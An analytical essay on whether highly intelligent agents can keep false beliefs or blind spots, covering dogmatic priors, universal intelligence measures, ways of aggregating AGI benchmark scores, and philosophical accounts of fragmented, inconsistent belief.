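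But the agent has to estimate this benefit using the beliefs it already has. Imagine the man who wants to avoid suffering is 99 per cent sure that he doesn't feel pain on Tuesdays. He expects a Tuesday treatment to cause him 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units of pain on average, which is much less than the 1 unit he expects on Monday. He would switch to Monday only if he thought the chance of feeling pain on Tuesday was more than 10 per cent.

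Someone now offers him a perfectly reliable test. He thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that it will confirm that Tuesday is painless, and a 1 per cent chance that it will lead him to switch to Monday, where he would suffer 1 unit of pain. By his estimate, his expected pain is 0.01 units with the test and 0.1 without it, so he thinks the test is worth 0.09 units a week. It would actually save him 9 units a week. Because he undervalues the test by a factor of a hundred, he would probably turn it down if it involved even a little trouble.

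If he is completely certain, he will think the test worthless, and he may also resist being cured. In Arbital's entry, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the murders and doesn't want them to happen. Suppose we offer the deluded man a pill that would make him believe in Tuesday pain. He foresees that he would start booking Mondays and suffer 1 unit a week, where he now expects none, so he believes the pill would harm him.

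Arbital's entry discusses a similar argument about a mind that thinks the sky is green. Such a mind would not want to rewrite itself to believe that the sky is blue, since it would expect the new belief to be false. According to the entry, however, a mind that thinks the sky is very probably green, but might be blue, has a reason to check its sensors and change its mind accordingly. No sensor reading would give a paperclip maximiser a comparable reason to stop wanting paperclips, so false beliefs may be easier to dislodge than strange goals.

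This is a good reason to expect most false beliefs to be less durable than odd goals. But it depends on the words "might be blue". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

new probability of a hypothesis = (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true × old probability of the hypothesis) ÷ overall probability of the evidence

Suppose the deluded man initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he feels pain on Tuesdays. He then finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if he does than if he doesn't. This raises his estimate to about 9 per cent, not quite enough to make him book a Monday. A second, independent piece of equally good evidence raises it to about 91 per cent. Even if he had started at one in a million, three such pieces would have raised his estimate to about 50 per cent.

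If he starts with a probability of zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the answer stays zero however much evidence he sees. (If he also thought the evidence could never occur, the rule would divide zero by zero and give no answer.) He would keep booking Tuesdays for the rest of his life, even if he applied the rule flawlessly and had unlimited evidence.

It's hard to see how a person could keep this up. The man feels the pain every week, so each Wednesday morning he has to decide that he dreamt it, then explain away the clinic's notes and the neighbours' complaints about the screaming. His mistake at least leads him to do the thing he is wrong about, so he gets evidence that he is wrong.

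Mistakes that make an agent *avoid* something can last much longer. The machine described earlier chooses between Supplier A's certain 100 paperclips and Supplier B's even chance of 300 or none. After one missed delivery, it hastily concludes that B delivers only one time in five. It now expects 0.2 × 300 = 60 clips per order from B, so it orders from A and gets 100, which is 50 fewer than B's true average of 150. A few more orders from B would probably correct the estimate. But the machine expects each of them to bring 40 fewer clips than an order from A, so it will try B only if it thinks it could be wrong and expects to place enough orders later to make the experiment worthwhile. Otherwise, it may keep ordering from A forever without making another reasoning mistake.

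An agent may also fix its behaviour without fixing its belief. The man whose work suffers when he is in pain expects to make 1,000 clips each week but finds he has made 800. A competent planner would investigate. He can't entertain the correct explanation, but he might decide that the clinic uses a drug on Tuesdays that makes him clumsy, and move his treatment to Monday. He would then make 980 clips a week, as many as if he had never been deluded. He is less likely to correct his behaviour this way if his goal is to avoid suffering, because his false belief also distorts his record of how well he is doing. He thinks he suffered nothing last Tuesday, so he sees no shortfall to investigate.

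### Working around the flaw

Bostrom's best reply to the overlap argument is that an agent can get good results in a domain without reasoning well about it. It can delegate the task to an expert or, like the gambler who never bets, choose a plan that avoids the domain. Either strategy can make a blind spot much less harmful to the agent's goal.

A skilled negotiator who can't tell people's moods from their faces might lose £20,000 on a deal as a result. She could bring a colleague who reads faces well and charges £500, or negotiate by letter, which might take longer and cost her £2,000. If she brings the colleague, her blind spot costs her £500 instead of £20,000. In general, an agent that knows about its flaw should lose no more than the difference in value between the best plan and the best plan that avoids the flaw. A very intelligent agent can usually think of more plans, so its skill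 elsewhere makes up for much of the harm the flaw would do.

This works for the negotiator because she knows what she can't do, but the deluded paperclip maker is unaware of his blind spot. Suppose he could hire a manager who would always book his treatment for a Monday and would charge 30 clips a week.

| Plan | Clips he expects | Clips he gets |
|---|---|---|
| Book Tuesday himself | 1,000 | 800 |
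| Book Monday himself | 980 | 980 |
| Hire the manager | 950 | 950 |

The manager would make him 150 clips a week better off, but he thinks he would be 50 worse off, so he won't hire one. He might still benefit by luck, if he already had a manager for some other reason and never interfered with the bookings.

Delegation also fails when the flaw affects everything an agent does. Someone who can't add may hire an accountant, but will then have trouble checking the bill. A general inability to handle probabilities is worse, because choosing an adviser requires judging who is likely to be right. Some decisions also have to be made too quickly to consult anyone.

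Advisers also have goals of their own. If the negotiator's colleague realises how much she depends on him, he can raise his fee or take a bribe from the other side, and she won't see it in his face. A superintelligence that reasoned badly about one subject might get by with honest advice from ordinary people who understood that subject, but they might not be willing to give it if the superintelligence wanted to turn them into paperclips.

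## Can intelligence be measured without choosing a goal?

If intelligence is always the ability to achieve some goal, the standard seems too easy to meet. A program that plays Go better than any human would count as highly intelligent, because winning at Go is its only goal. It has no knowledge of history and can't read faces, but neither ability would help it win, so lacking them wouldn't count against it. Yet few people would call the program generally intelligent.

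The objection is stronger for simpler systems. A noughts-and-crosses program that never makes a bad move cannot play any better. Even a marble in a bowl seems to pass Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, since it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent than a doctor who occasionally misses a diagnosis.

Bostrom's critics could reply that they only wanted to know when a blind spot hinders an agent, not to compare the intelligence of agents with different goals. But that comparison requires a measure that covers more than one goal, and Bostrom also needs such a measure to speak of an agent's level of intelligence.

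The usual way to measure intelligence without choosing a goal is to count breadth as well as skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a framework by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (performance on specific tasks) from breadth (generality across tasks). A Go program, for example, has great depth but almost no breadth.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions. The psychologist Robert Sternberg's definition, skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, is close to what Bostrom's critics have in mind. But Legg and Hutter point out that many of the definitions also require an agent to adapt to different objectives and surroundings. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

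### Averaging over every environment

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) set out to express this definition mathematically. They agree with Bostrom's critics that intelligence needs a goal, because without one it would have no observable consequences, but they don't want the measure to depend on any particular goal. They don't consider an agent intelligent if it can handle only one fixed and known environment, and they note that computers play chess largely by brute-force search.

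In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments. One might reward winning at chess, and another escaping from a maze. A list of environments is therefore also a list of goals, and an average over the whole list does not explicitly favour any one of them.

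Even within one environment, it isn't always obvious which agent has done better. Legg and Hutter describe a game that pays 1 for choosing "1" and nothing for choosing "0". One agent tosses a coin every round. The other chooses "0" for 100 rounds, then "1" until round 5,000, and tosses a coin after that. After 100 rounds, the coin-tosser has about 50 points and the other agent has none, but after 5,000 rounds, the coin-tosser has about 2,500 and the other has 4,900. Which agent is better depends on how much we value early rewards. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine this by allowing only environments that pay out no more than 1 in total.

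They call the resulting measure universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that says what it will do after any possible history.
- μ is an environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could describe, even ones that behave randomly.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
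- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that μ gets in the average. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for most.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job.

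### What a blind spot does to the score

Suppose there were only four environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. An agent is perfect in three of them but has a blind spot that leaves it with no reward in the fourth.

| Environment where the agent is blind | Length of program | Weight | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.875 |
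| D | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.875 |

Total failure in A lowers the score four times as much as total failure in D. A program that is perfect in D and useless everywhere else scores only 0.125, so a narrow program like the Go program gets a low score.

A score of zero overstates the effect of most real blindness, because an agent that guessed would usually earn some reward. If guessing earned half the available reward, blindness in A would leave a score of 0.75 and blindness in D would leave 0.9375. To earn nothing, an agent would have to be wrong very consistently, which takes as much skill as being right.

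For any blind spot, the effect on the score is:

fall in score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × (cost of the blind spot in μ)

So the measure still depends on how much a blind spot lowers the agent's performance on each goal, and it adds up these losses with weights. A critic who says that a flaw counts only where it affects performance on a goal can accept every term in the sum. Since the measure includes every environment that a program can describe, it includes some that reward getting right exactly what the agent gets wrong.

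The drop in score may be tiny, though. A game that rewarded forecasting the weather in one small village would take a long program to specify. Even if that program were only 100 bits long, failing at the game would lower the score by less than 10^(−30). This suits Bostrom, who wants to be able to call a machine that fails at such a game superintelligent.

But the same weights also allow much bigger gaps. Suppose the list of environments continued for ever, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. An agent that was perfect in the ten simplest environments and got nothing in any of the others would score 0.999. Whenever the weights on an endless list add up to 1, some finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight. An agent could therefore be hopeless with people, companies and planets, which all need long descriptions, and still score extremely well.

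### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, more formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Often this hardly matters, because translating between two such machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the program is. But universal intelligence halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program length, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

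In the toy case, we could pick a language in which D takes 1 bit and A takes 3. The agent blind in A would then score 0.875 and the agent blind in D would score 0.5, reversing their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Hutter himself helped to show how serious this problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), he and Jan Leike studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence score if it and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter proved that if the measure uses a suitably chosen different machine, AIXI's score can be as close to zero as you like. They took AIXI's first move and added an environment in which that move leads to no reward ever again, while any other move leads to full reward for ever. They then chose a language that gives this environment nearly all the weight.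 In a similar way, they could make "do nothing" score almost as high as any policy can. They concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The languages in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Finding a natural programming language to replace them could rescue the measure. One suggestion is to allow only languages that a short program can translate into a standard one, but then we have to choose the standard. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist.

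The choice is partly technical, but it also depends on how we define intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has defined it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which suggests giving complex environments more weight than simple ones, at least up to a point. That could reverse the agents' ranking in the toy case, as changing the language did.

We could also state the goals separately from the environments and give each goal its own weight. Suppose an engineer who thinks NASA faked the moon landings scores 1 at building bridges, 1 at chess and 0.2 at planning a moon landing. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, she scores 0.92 overall. A space agency might prefer weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which would give her 0.36. This measure is no less objective than universal intelligence, and it is easier to see where the judgement comes in.

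### An agent that never dares to try

Leike and Hutter also found a single false belief that can ruin an agent's performance at almost everything: the belief that disaster will follow if the agent ever departs from one particular policy. A prior is the set of beliefs an agent has before it sees any evidence, and they call a prior that includes this belief dogmatic.

Suppose an agent can pull a left lever or a right lever each round. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 and the right one gives 0.9. But the agent initially believes there is a 99 per cent chance that its first pull of the right lever will stop all rewards for ever, and a 1 per cent chance that the world is normal.

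1. The agent expects 0.1 a round from the left lever. Even if it somehow knew what the right lever pays in a normal world, it would expect only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 from pulling it, so it pulls the left.
2. The left lever pays 0.1, as it would whether or not the suspicion was true. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely on both hypotheses leaves their probabilities where they were.
3. The agent starts the next round with the same beliefs, and pulls the left lever again.

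This continues forever. Leike and Hutter's general result is that for any policy a computer could follow and any threshold above zero, there is a prior that makes AIXI stick to the policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more reward than the threshold. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds the trap slightly differently. It pairs every possible environment with a twin that is identical until the agent deviates from the policy, and gives the twin much more weight.

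The deluded man who was certain that he felt no pain on Tuesdays could not learn because he gave the truth a probability of zero. The dogmatic agent is more reasonable, since it gives every computable environment a positive probability. A single reward from the right lever would refute its suspicion completely, but it never sees one because it expects to lose all future reward if it tries that lever. The machine that wrongly avoided Supplier B was in a similar position, but it expected to lose only 40 paperclips on a trial order.

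The belief does enormous damage because it concerns what happens if the agent does anything differently, which matters for nearly every goal. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI averages 1/3, while an agent that tossed a coin would average 1/2. Under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid", they also prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible universal intelligence score. The number of things an agent is wrong about is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will reduce its performance.

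It is also hard to say what the agent does badly. It revises its beliefs correctly and plans perfectly based on them. It learns to predict the results of its own actions and is wrong only about actions it never takes. By Bostrom's definition, which counts prediction and planning, it has a good deal of intelligence, although it can achieve almost nothing.

Designers can reduce the danger by making agents explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The agent with the levers would pick the normal world about once in a hundred draws, pull the right lever and discover its mistake. But if its original belief had been correct, pulling that lever would have ended all its rewards. Leike and Hutter complain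 that one well-known exploring agent has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The proofs show that a perfect reasoner with one bad starting belief may never correct it. Nobody would build such a dogmatic prior on purpose, and the proofs give no reason to think one is likely to arise by accident.

### Ten abilities instead of every environment

Researchers who test real AI systems can't average over every possible environment, so they choose a list of tasks or abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took theirs from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems out of 100, with up to 10 points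 for each of ten abilities.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, made up as follows:

| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 |

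The lack of this ability is not obvious in ordinary use, because users can paste whole documents into the model's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion". If it helps the model as much as the face-reading colleague helps the negotiator, Bostrom's critics would have no reason to count the gap against the model. Hendrycks and colleagues count it anyway, because they want to test the abilities themselves. They add that the workaround fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context, so it hides the gap only on short jobs.

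In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that weighting abilities equally makes sense. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed gets 9 points for it even if it stores no memories, yet a system that forgets every session may not be generally intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to share the worry. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system could score 90 while having "a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. But adding scores together is a poor way to measure something limited by its weakest parts.

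A total score below 100 doesn't show whether a system is mediocre at everything or excellent at most things and unable to do one. A score of 100 is unambiguous because an average can reach 100 only if every ability does, so a system with any gap fails to qualify as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition this way and says that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not pass because their profiles are uneven.

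### Do strengths make up for a blind spot?

Suppose an agent scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth. Several reasonable ways of combining these scores give very different results. The table shows each result, and what it would be if the agent improved by 0.1 in either a strong domain or the weak one.

| Method | Original score | One strong domain rises to 1.0 | Weak domain rises to 0.2 |
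|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. A gain of 0.1 counts the same in every domain, so strengths can fully make up for a blind spot. Economists face the same issue when they measure national wellbeing. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) points out that a lopsided country can score as well as a balanced one under this method. The arithmetic mean suits an agent that will face a random mix of jobs, each in one domain, where failing at one job does not affect the others.

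The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It treats equal proportional changes alike, so doubling the weak score would make up for halving any one of the strong ones. Strong scores can therefore compensate for a weak one, but not for a score of zero, which makes the whole mean zero.

The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which are 1/0.9 nine times and 1/0.1 once. It is the right average for an agent that must do an equal amount of work in every domain, one domain at a time, at speeds given by its scores. The nine strong domains would together take 10 units of time, and the weak one would take another 10. The agent would therefore spend half its time on the weak domain, and getting even faster at the others would barely help.

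The minimum depends only on an agent's weakest domain. Using it as the overall score assumes that strengths elsewhere never make up for that weakness. *Position* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI evaluations, calls the minimum the conservative end of a family of averages, and argues that evaluators should state and justify their choice instead of using the arithmetic mean by default. Even the minimum can overstate how often an agent will succeed at a job. If the job requires success in all ten domains, and the scores are independent chances of success, an agent that scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth will succeed about 3.9 per cent of the time (0.9⁹ × 0.1), well below its weakest score.

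All four methods belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches −∞. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes averaging the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so that a system must do well under both lenient and strict rules. He applied this to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, although his total for GPT-5 is 58, one point higher than theirs.

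| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 stored no long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. It comes out at 16 because Fourati replaces each zero with a very small positive number. The size of that number is arbitrary, and making it a thousand times smaller would have halved GPT-5's geometric mean to about 8. In support of his own measure, which gives GPT-5 24, he notes that 24 is closer than 58 to the model's scores on a difficult reasoning test, which were about 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

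Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely we divide the domains. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, which is an average of five skills. It got full marks for three of them, half marks for induction and nothing for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce the 70 to 19. If we kept dividing, we would eventually find a zero in everyone's profile, because everyone has some small thing they can't do at all. Under the minimum rule, every human being would then have no intelligence.

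Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this, because "virtually all domains of interest" is neither an average nor a minimum. A machine can meet the definition even if it is terrible at a few domains. Such a machine might still fail at a plan that requires every domain at once, so anyone who infers from "superintelligent" that the plan would succeed has changed the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. Some critics say the argument for AI risk makes this mistake.

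### When the choice hardly matters

The choice of weights might matter little in practice if agents that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else, because any sensible weights would then rank them in roughly the same order.

There is some evidence for this. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI models handle long texts, combines three scores for each of 26 models by the harmonic mean. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places, and even the minimum produced a very similar order. This happened although the methods can give quite different numbers. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. (The paper gives the harmonic mean as 50.6, which appears to be a slip.)

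*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor explained much of the difference between them. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. But the pattern may not last. Reynolds also cites preliminary work by Krakauer on four benchmarks, in which the largest factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64 per cent once the sample included models that reason at length before answering.

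Correlations like these also don't reveal any weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so leaving that ability out would not change their order. Similar rankings therefore show that we can often tell which of two models is more capable without agreeing on goals, but they help much less in deciding whether either is generally intelligent.

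Legg has since co-authored a more practical approach, a Google DeepMind framework that divides general intelligence into ten faculties and compares AI systems' capabilities with those of humans (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a public competition to build tests for it, because too few existed. The comparison with humans gives the scores a familiar scale, but somebody still has to decide which faculties to include. Molina (2026) observes in *What Is an Intelligent System?* that there is no consensus on which tasks a combined score should include or how to weight them.

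Reynolds (2026) argues that evaluators should determine whether scores share a scale before adding them, since a gain of 0.05 in law may not be the same amount of improvement as a gain of 0.05 in mathematics. They should also determine beforehand whether a gain in one domain may offset a failure in the other, which depends on what the system is for.

His main example is an imaginary law firm that tests an AI research assistant. After a lawyer has checked them, the assistant's memos on termination clauses meet the firm's standards. Its memos on reasonable notice contain too many errors, including two citations that nobody can trace. The average across both kinds of memo might look acceptable, but the firm has decided that no other success can offset an untraceable citation. It can still use the assistant for termination clauses, where its weakness on reasonable notice does no harm.

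## Can people be irrational about one thing and sound about the rest?

The engineer who thinks NASA faked the moon landings has designed sound bridges so far, but classical logic gives us a reason to think her beliefs about Apollo could affect her beliefs about steel. If she contradicts herself about anything, every other claim follows from her beliefs, including false claims about bridges.

### How a contradiction implies everything

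Suppose that when she argues about Apollo, she believes that the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the moon missions, was too weak to reach the moon. When she talks shop with other engineers, she believes that it was powerful enough. She could then argue as follows:

1. The Saturn V was powerful enough to reach the moon.
2. So either the Saturn V was powerful enough to reach the moon, or this footbridge can carry a tank.
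3. The Saturn V was not powerful enough to reach the moon.
4. So this footbridge can carry a tank.

Step 2 follows from step 1 because an "either/or" claim is true if at least one half is true. Step 4 follows because step 3 rules out one half and leaves the other. We make both of these inferences every day. The same steps would work with anything in place of the footbridge, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

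Some logicians respond by changing the logic. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis describes those who reject the move to step 4 because they think a claim could be both true and false. If the claim about the Saturn V were both, steps 2 and 3 would be true and the footbridge would still collapse. Lewis replies that nothing could literally be both true and false, though he admits that he can't defend this view against people who have called so much else into question.

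We don't have to settle that dispute, because people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. To reach step 4, the engineer would have to think about both of her beliefs about the rocket at once, not be bothered that they conflict, and then deliberately draw a silly conclusion. But she still has two beliefs that can't both be true, and we need to explain why they don't damage her reasoning more.

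### How much irrationality a mind can hold

The philosopher Donald Davidson called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he argued that we can call someone irrational only if we already understand most of what they think. For example, we can't credit a person with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless they have many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and related to water.

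The engineer needs many true beliefs to be wrong about Apollo. She has to know what the moon is, what rockets do, that people can stage a film, and that governments sometimes lie. Suppose she told us instead that the moon was a kind of soup, that NASA was married to it, and that filming an object made it heavier. We would start to wonder what she meant by "moon" and "NASA", rather than just count these as three more false beliefs about space. After enough such claims, we would give up trying to say what she believed.

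Davidson argues that a person can be irrational about some things but not about everything. He treats the difference as a matter of degree. We can easily understand small departures from good sense in a person who is otherwise like us, but large ones make it harder to describe that person as having beliefs at all.

He doesn't say how large is too large, but the limit seems generous. Someone can be rational enough to have beliefs and still be far too irrational to get what they want. The man who is certain that he never feels pain on Tuesdays is very bad at avoiding pain, but he has no trouble making himself understood.

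Davidson also wanted to explain how a largely rational mind could go wrong. He imagines a young man who very much wishes he had a shapely calf, and whose wish causes him to believe that he has one. The wish is no evidence for the belief. Between two people, a mental cause that isn't a reason is nothing odd. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my desire causes you to want a closer look, but it isn't your reason for wanting one, and you may not even know about it.

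Davidson suggests that a person's mind has partly independent parts, each with its own fairly consistent set of beliefs and desires, and that a desire in one part can cause a belief in another without being a reason to hold it. He describes the parts as overlapping territories and says we needn't imagine a little agent in each.

The philosopher John Heil raised two objections to Davidson's use of a divided mind to explain irrationality. Heil thought that the metaphor became implausible once anyone spelled it out, and that we could explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* sets out both objections and tries to answer them. Davidson himself saw another difficulty. We understand people by assuming that their beliefs mostly fit together, and every division we add lets more of them clash. If we divide a mind too freely, we can excuse any contradiction,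 and we lose the background of mostly sensible beliefs against which we could call one irrational.

### Beliefs that never meet

Davidson's divisions of the mind explain how a wish can sustain a belief. But many lapses happen simply because the person didn't think of two things at the same time.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak describes lapses of this sort in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983). He imagines a man called Smith who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, and holds a lit match near it so that he can see inside. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, since he lights bonfires, and he knows that the match is alight, since he wouldn't touch the tip. He isn't suicidal. Newspapers often carry stories like this, and we don't conclude that the man must have wanted to die.

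Cherniak's explanation relies on a standard model of memory. We can think about only around six items at once, and we lose them in less than half a minute unless we keep repeating them. Everything else we believe is in long-term storage, where it is more or less inert. We can draw a conclusion from two beliefs only if we bring both to mind together. Smith needed light, so he searched what he knew about lighting and found the match. He didn't search what he knew about starting fires, where his belief about flames and petrol was stored.

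Experts can also fail to connect things they know. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould causes clear spots in dishes of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria aren't growing. They seem to have remembered the mould as a nuisance that spoils experiments and the meaning of clear spots as a piece of theory, so they did not ask whether mould releases something that stops bacteria from growing.

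Cherniak therefore asks much less of a rational agent than many philosophers had. The agent must make some of the useful inferences open to it and remove some of its inconsistencies, but it need not do all of either. In *Feasible Inferences*, he adds that any agent must be able to make some inferences, although the ones it finds manageable could be very different from the ones people do.

No finite mind could do everything that perfect logic demands. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a set of beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false. Even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton and ran for 20 billion years, it could not get through 138 independent beliefs, because they have 2¹³⁸ combinations, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

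It can even be reasonable to hold inconsistent beliefs. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so she should believe that at least one is false. But if she adds that belief to the list, the beliefs on it can no longer all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who stands by every sentence in a book but apologises in the preface for its errors. Cherniak points out that the size of the list matters. Someone who said "it is raining, and that belief is false" would be confused.

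Smith's way of storing beliefs can also be worth having despite its risks. Searching all of a memory as large as ours would take far too long, so we look in the most likely place and usually find what we need. This lets Smith quickly remember where he left his matches, but it also makes accidents like his possible.

### Lewis's street and railway

Lewis gives an example from his own life in Princeton. For some time he believed three things:

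- Nassau Street ran roughly east–west.
- The railway nearby ran roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway were roughly parallel.

By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would cross at an angle of at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, but if the third were true, the angle could be no more than 20. Any two of the beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

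But Lewis never believed everything, and he says he never believed all three claims joined together either. His beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and he used different fragments in different situations. His beliefs about the street and the railway belonged to different fragments, while his belief that the street and the railway were parallel belonged to both.

| Beliefs in the fragment | What follows about the other line |
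|---|---|
| The street runs roughly east–west; the two are roughly parallel | The railway runs within 40 degrees of east–west |
| The railway runs roughly north–south; the two are roughly parallel | The street runs within 40 degrees of north–south |

Each fragment is consistent, so Lewis could reason inside it with ordinary logic and never reach an absurd conclusion, because the explosion needs premises from both. In his view, people mostly avoid trouble with inconsistent beliefs by not reasoning from mixtures of fragments. He was inclined to think this was the whole explanation, but admitted that the claim would take some defending.

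Someone who never combined beliefs from different fragments would avoid explosion but also miss many useful truths. Combining two beliefs is among the safest inferences, and it is how Smith would have noticed the danger.

The boundaries between fragments also don't prevent mistakes within a fragment. Both conclusions in the table follow logically. When Lewis finally brought his beliefs together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. So his beliefs about their directions were each wrong by about 45 degrees, and his belief that they were parallel was right. He could tell from the contradiction that he had made a mistake, but he would have needed a map or a compass to find out which beliefs were wrong.

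### Having information and being able to use it

Two later papers by the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), they describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack says at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't remember. It seems equally wrong to say simply that he knows her address or that he doesn't.

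Elga and Rayo compare this with a telephone directory. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized directories sorted by number, which contained the same listings as ordinary ones. A hacker who had only a number could use one to find its owner in seconds instead of reading hundreds of pages. To predict what people will do, we therefore need to know what information they have and for which purposes they can access it. Elga and Rayo propose recording this in a table with a row for each kind of situation.

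Their second paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), uses such tables to fix a fault in standard decision theory, which treats a rational agent as certain of every logical truth. In one example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic puzzle in the next few seconds. Watson then learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he should look, but on the standard theory he already knows the answer and has no reason to look.

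If a single set of degrees of confidence respects every *obvious* implication, it must also respect the difficult ones built out of them. Respecting an implication from A to B means being at least as confident of B as of A. Suppose the solution follows by 20 obvious steps from something Watson is certain of. If he respects each step, his confidence starts at 1 and never falls, so he is also certain of the solution.

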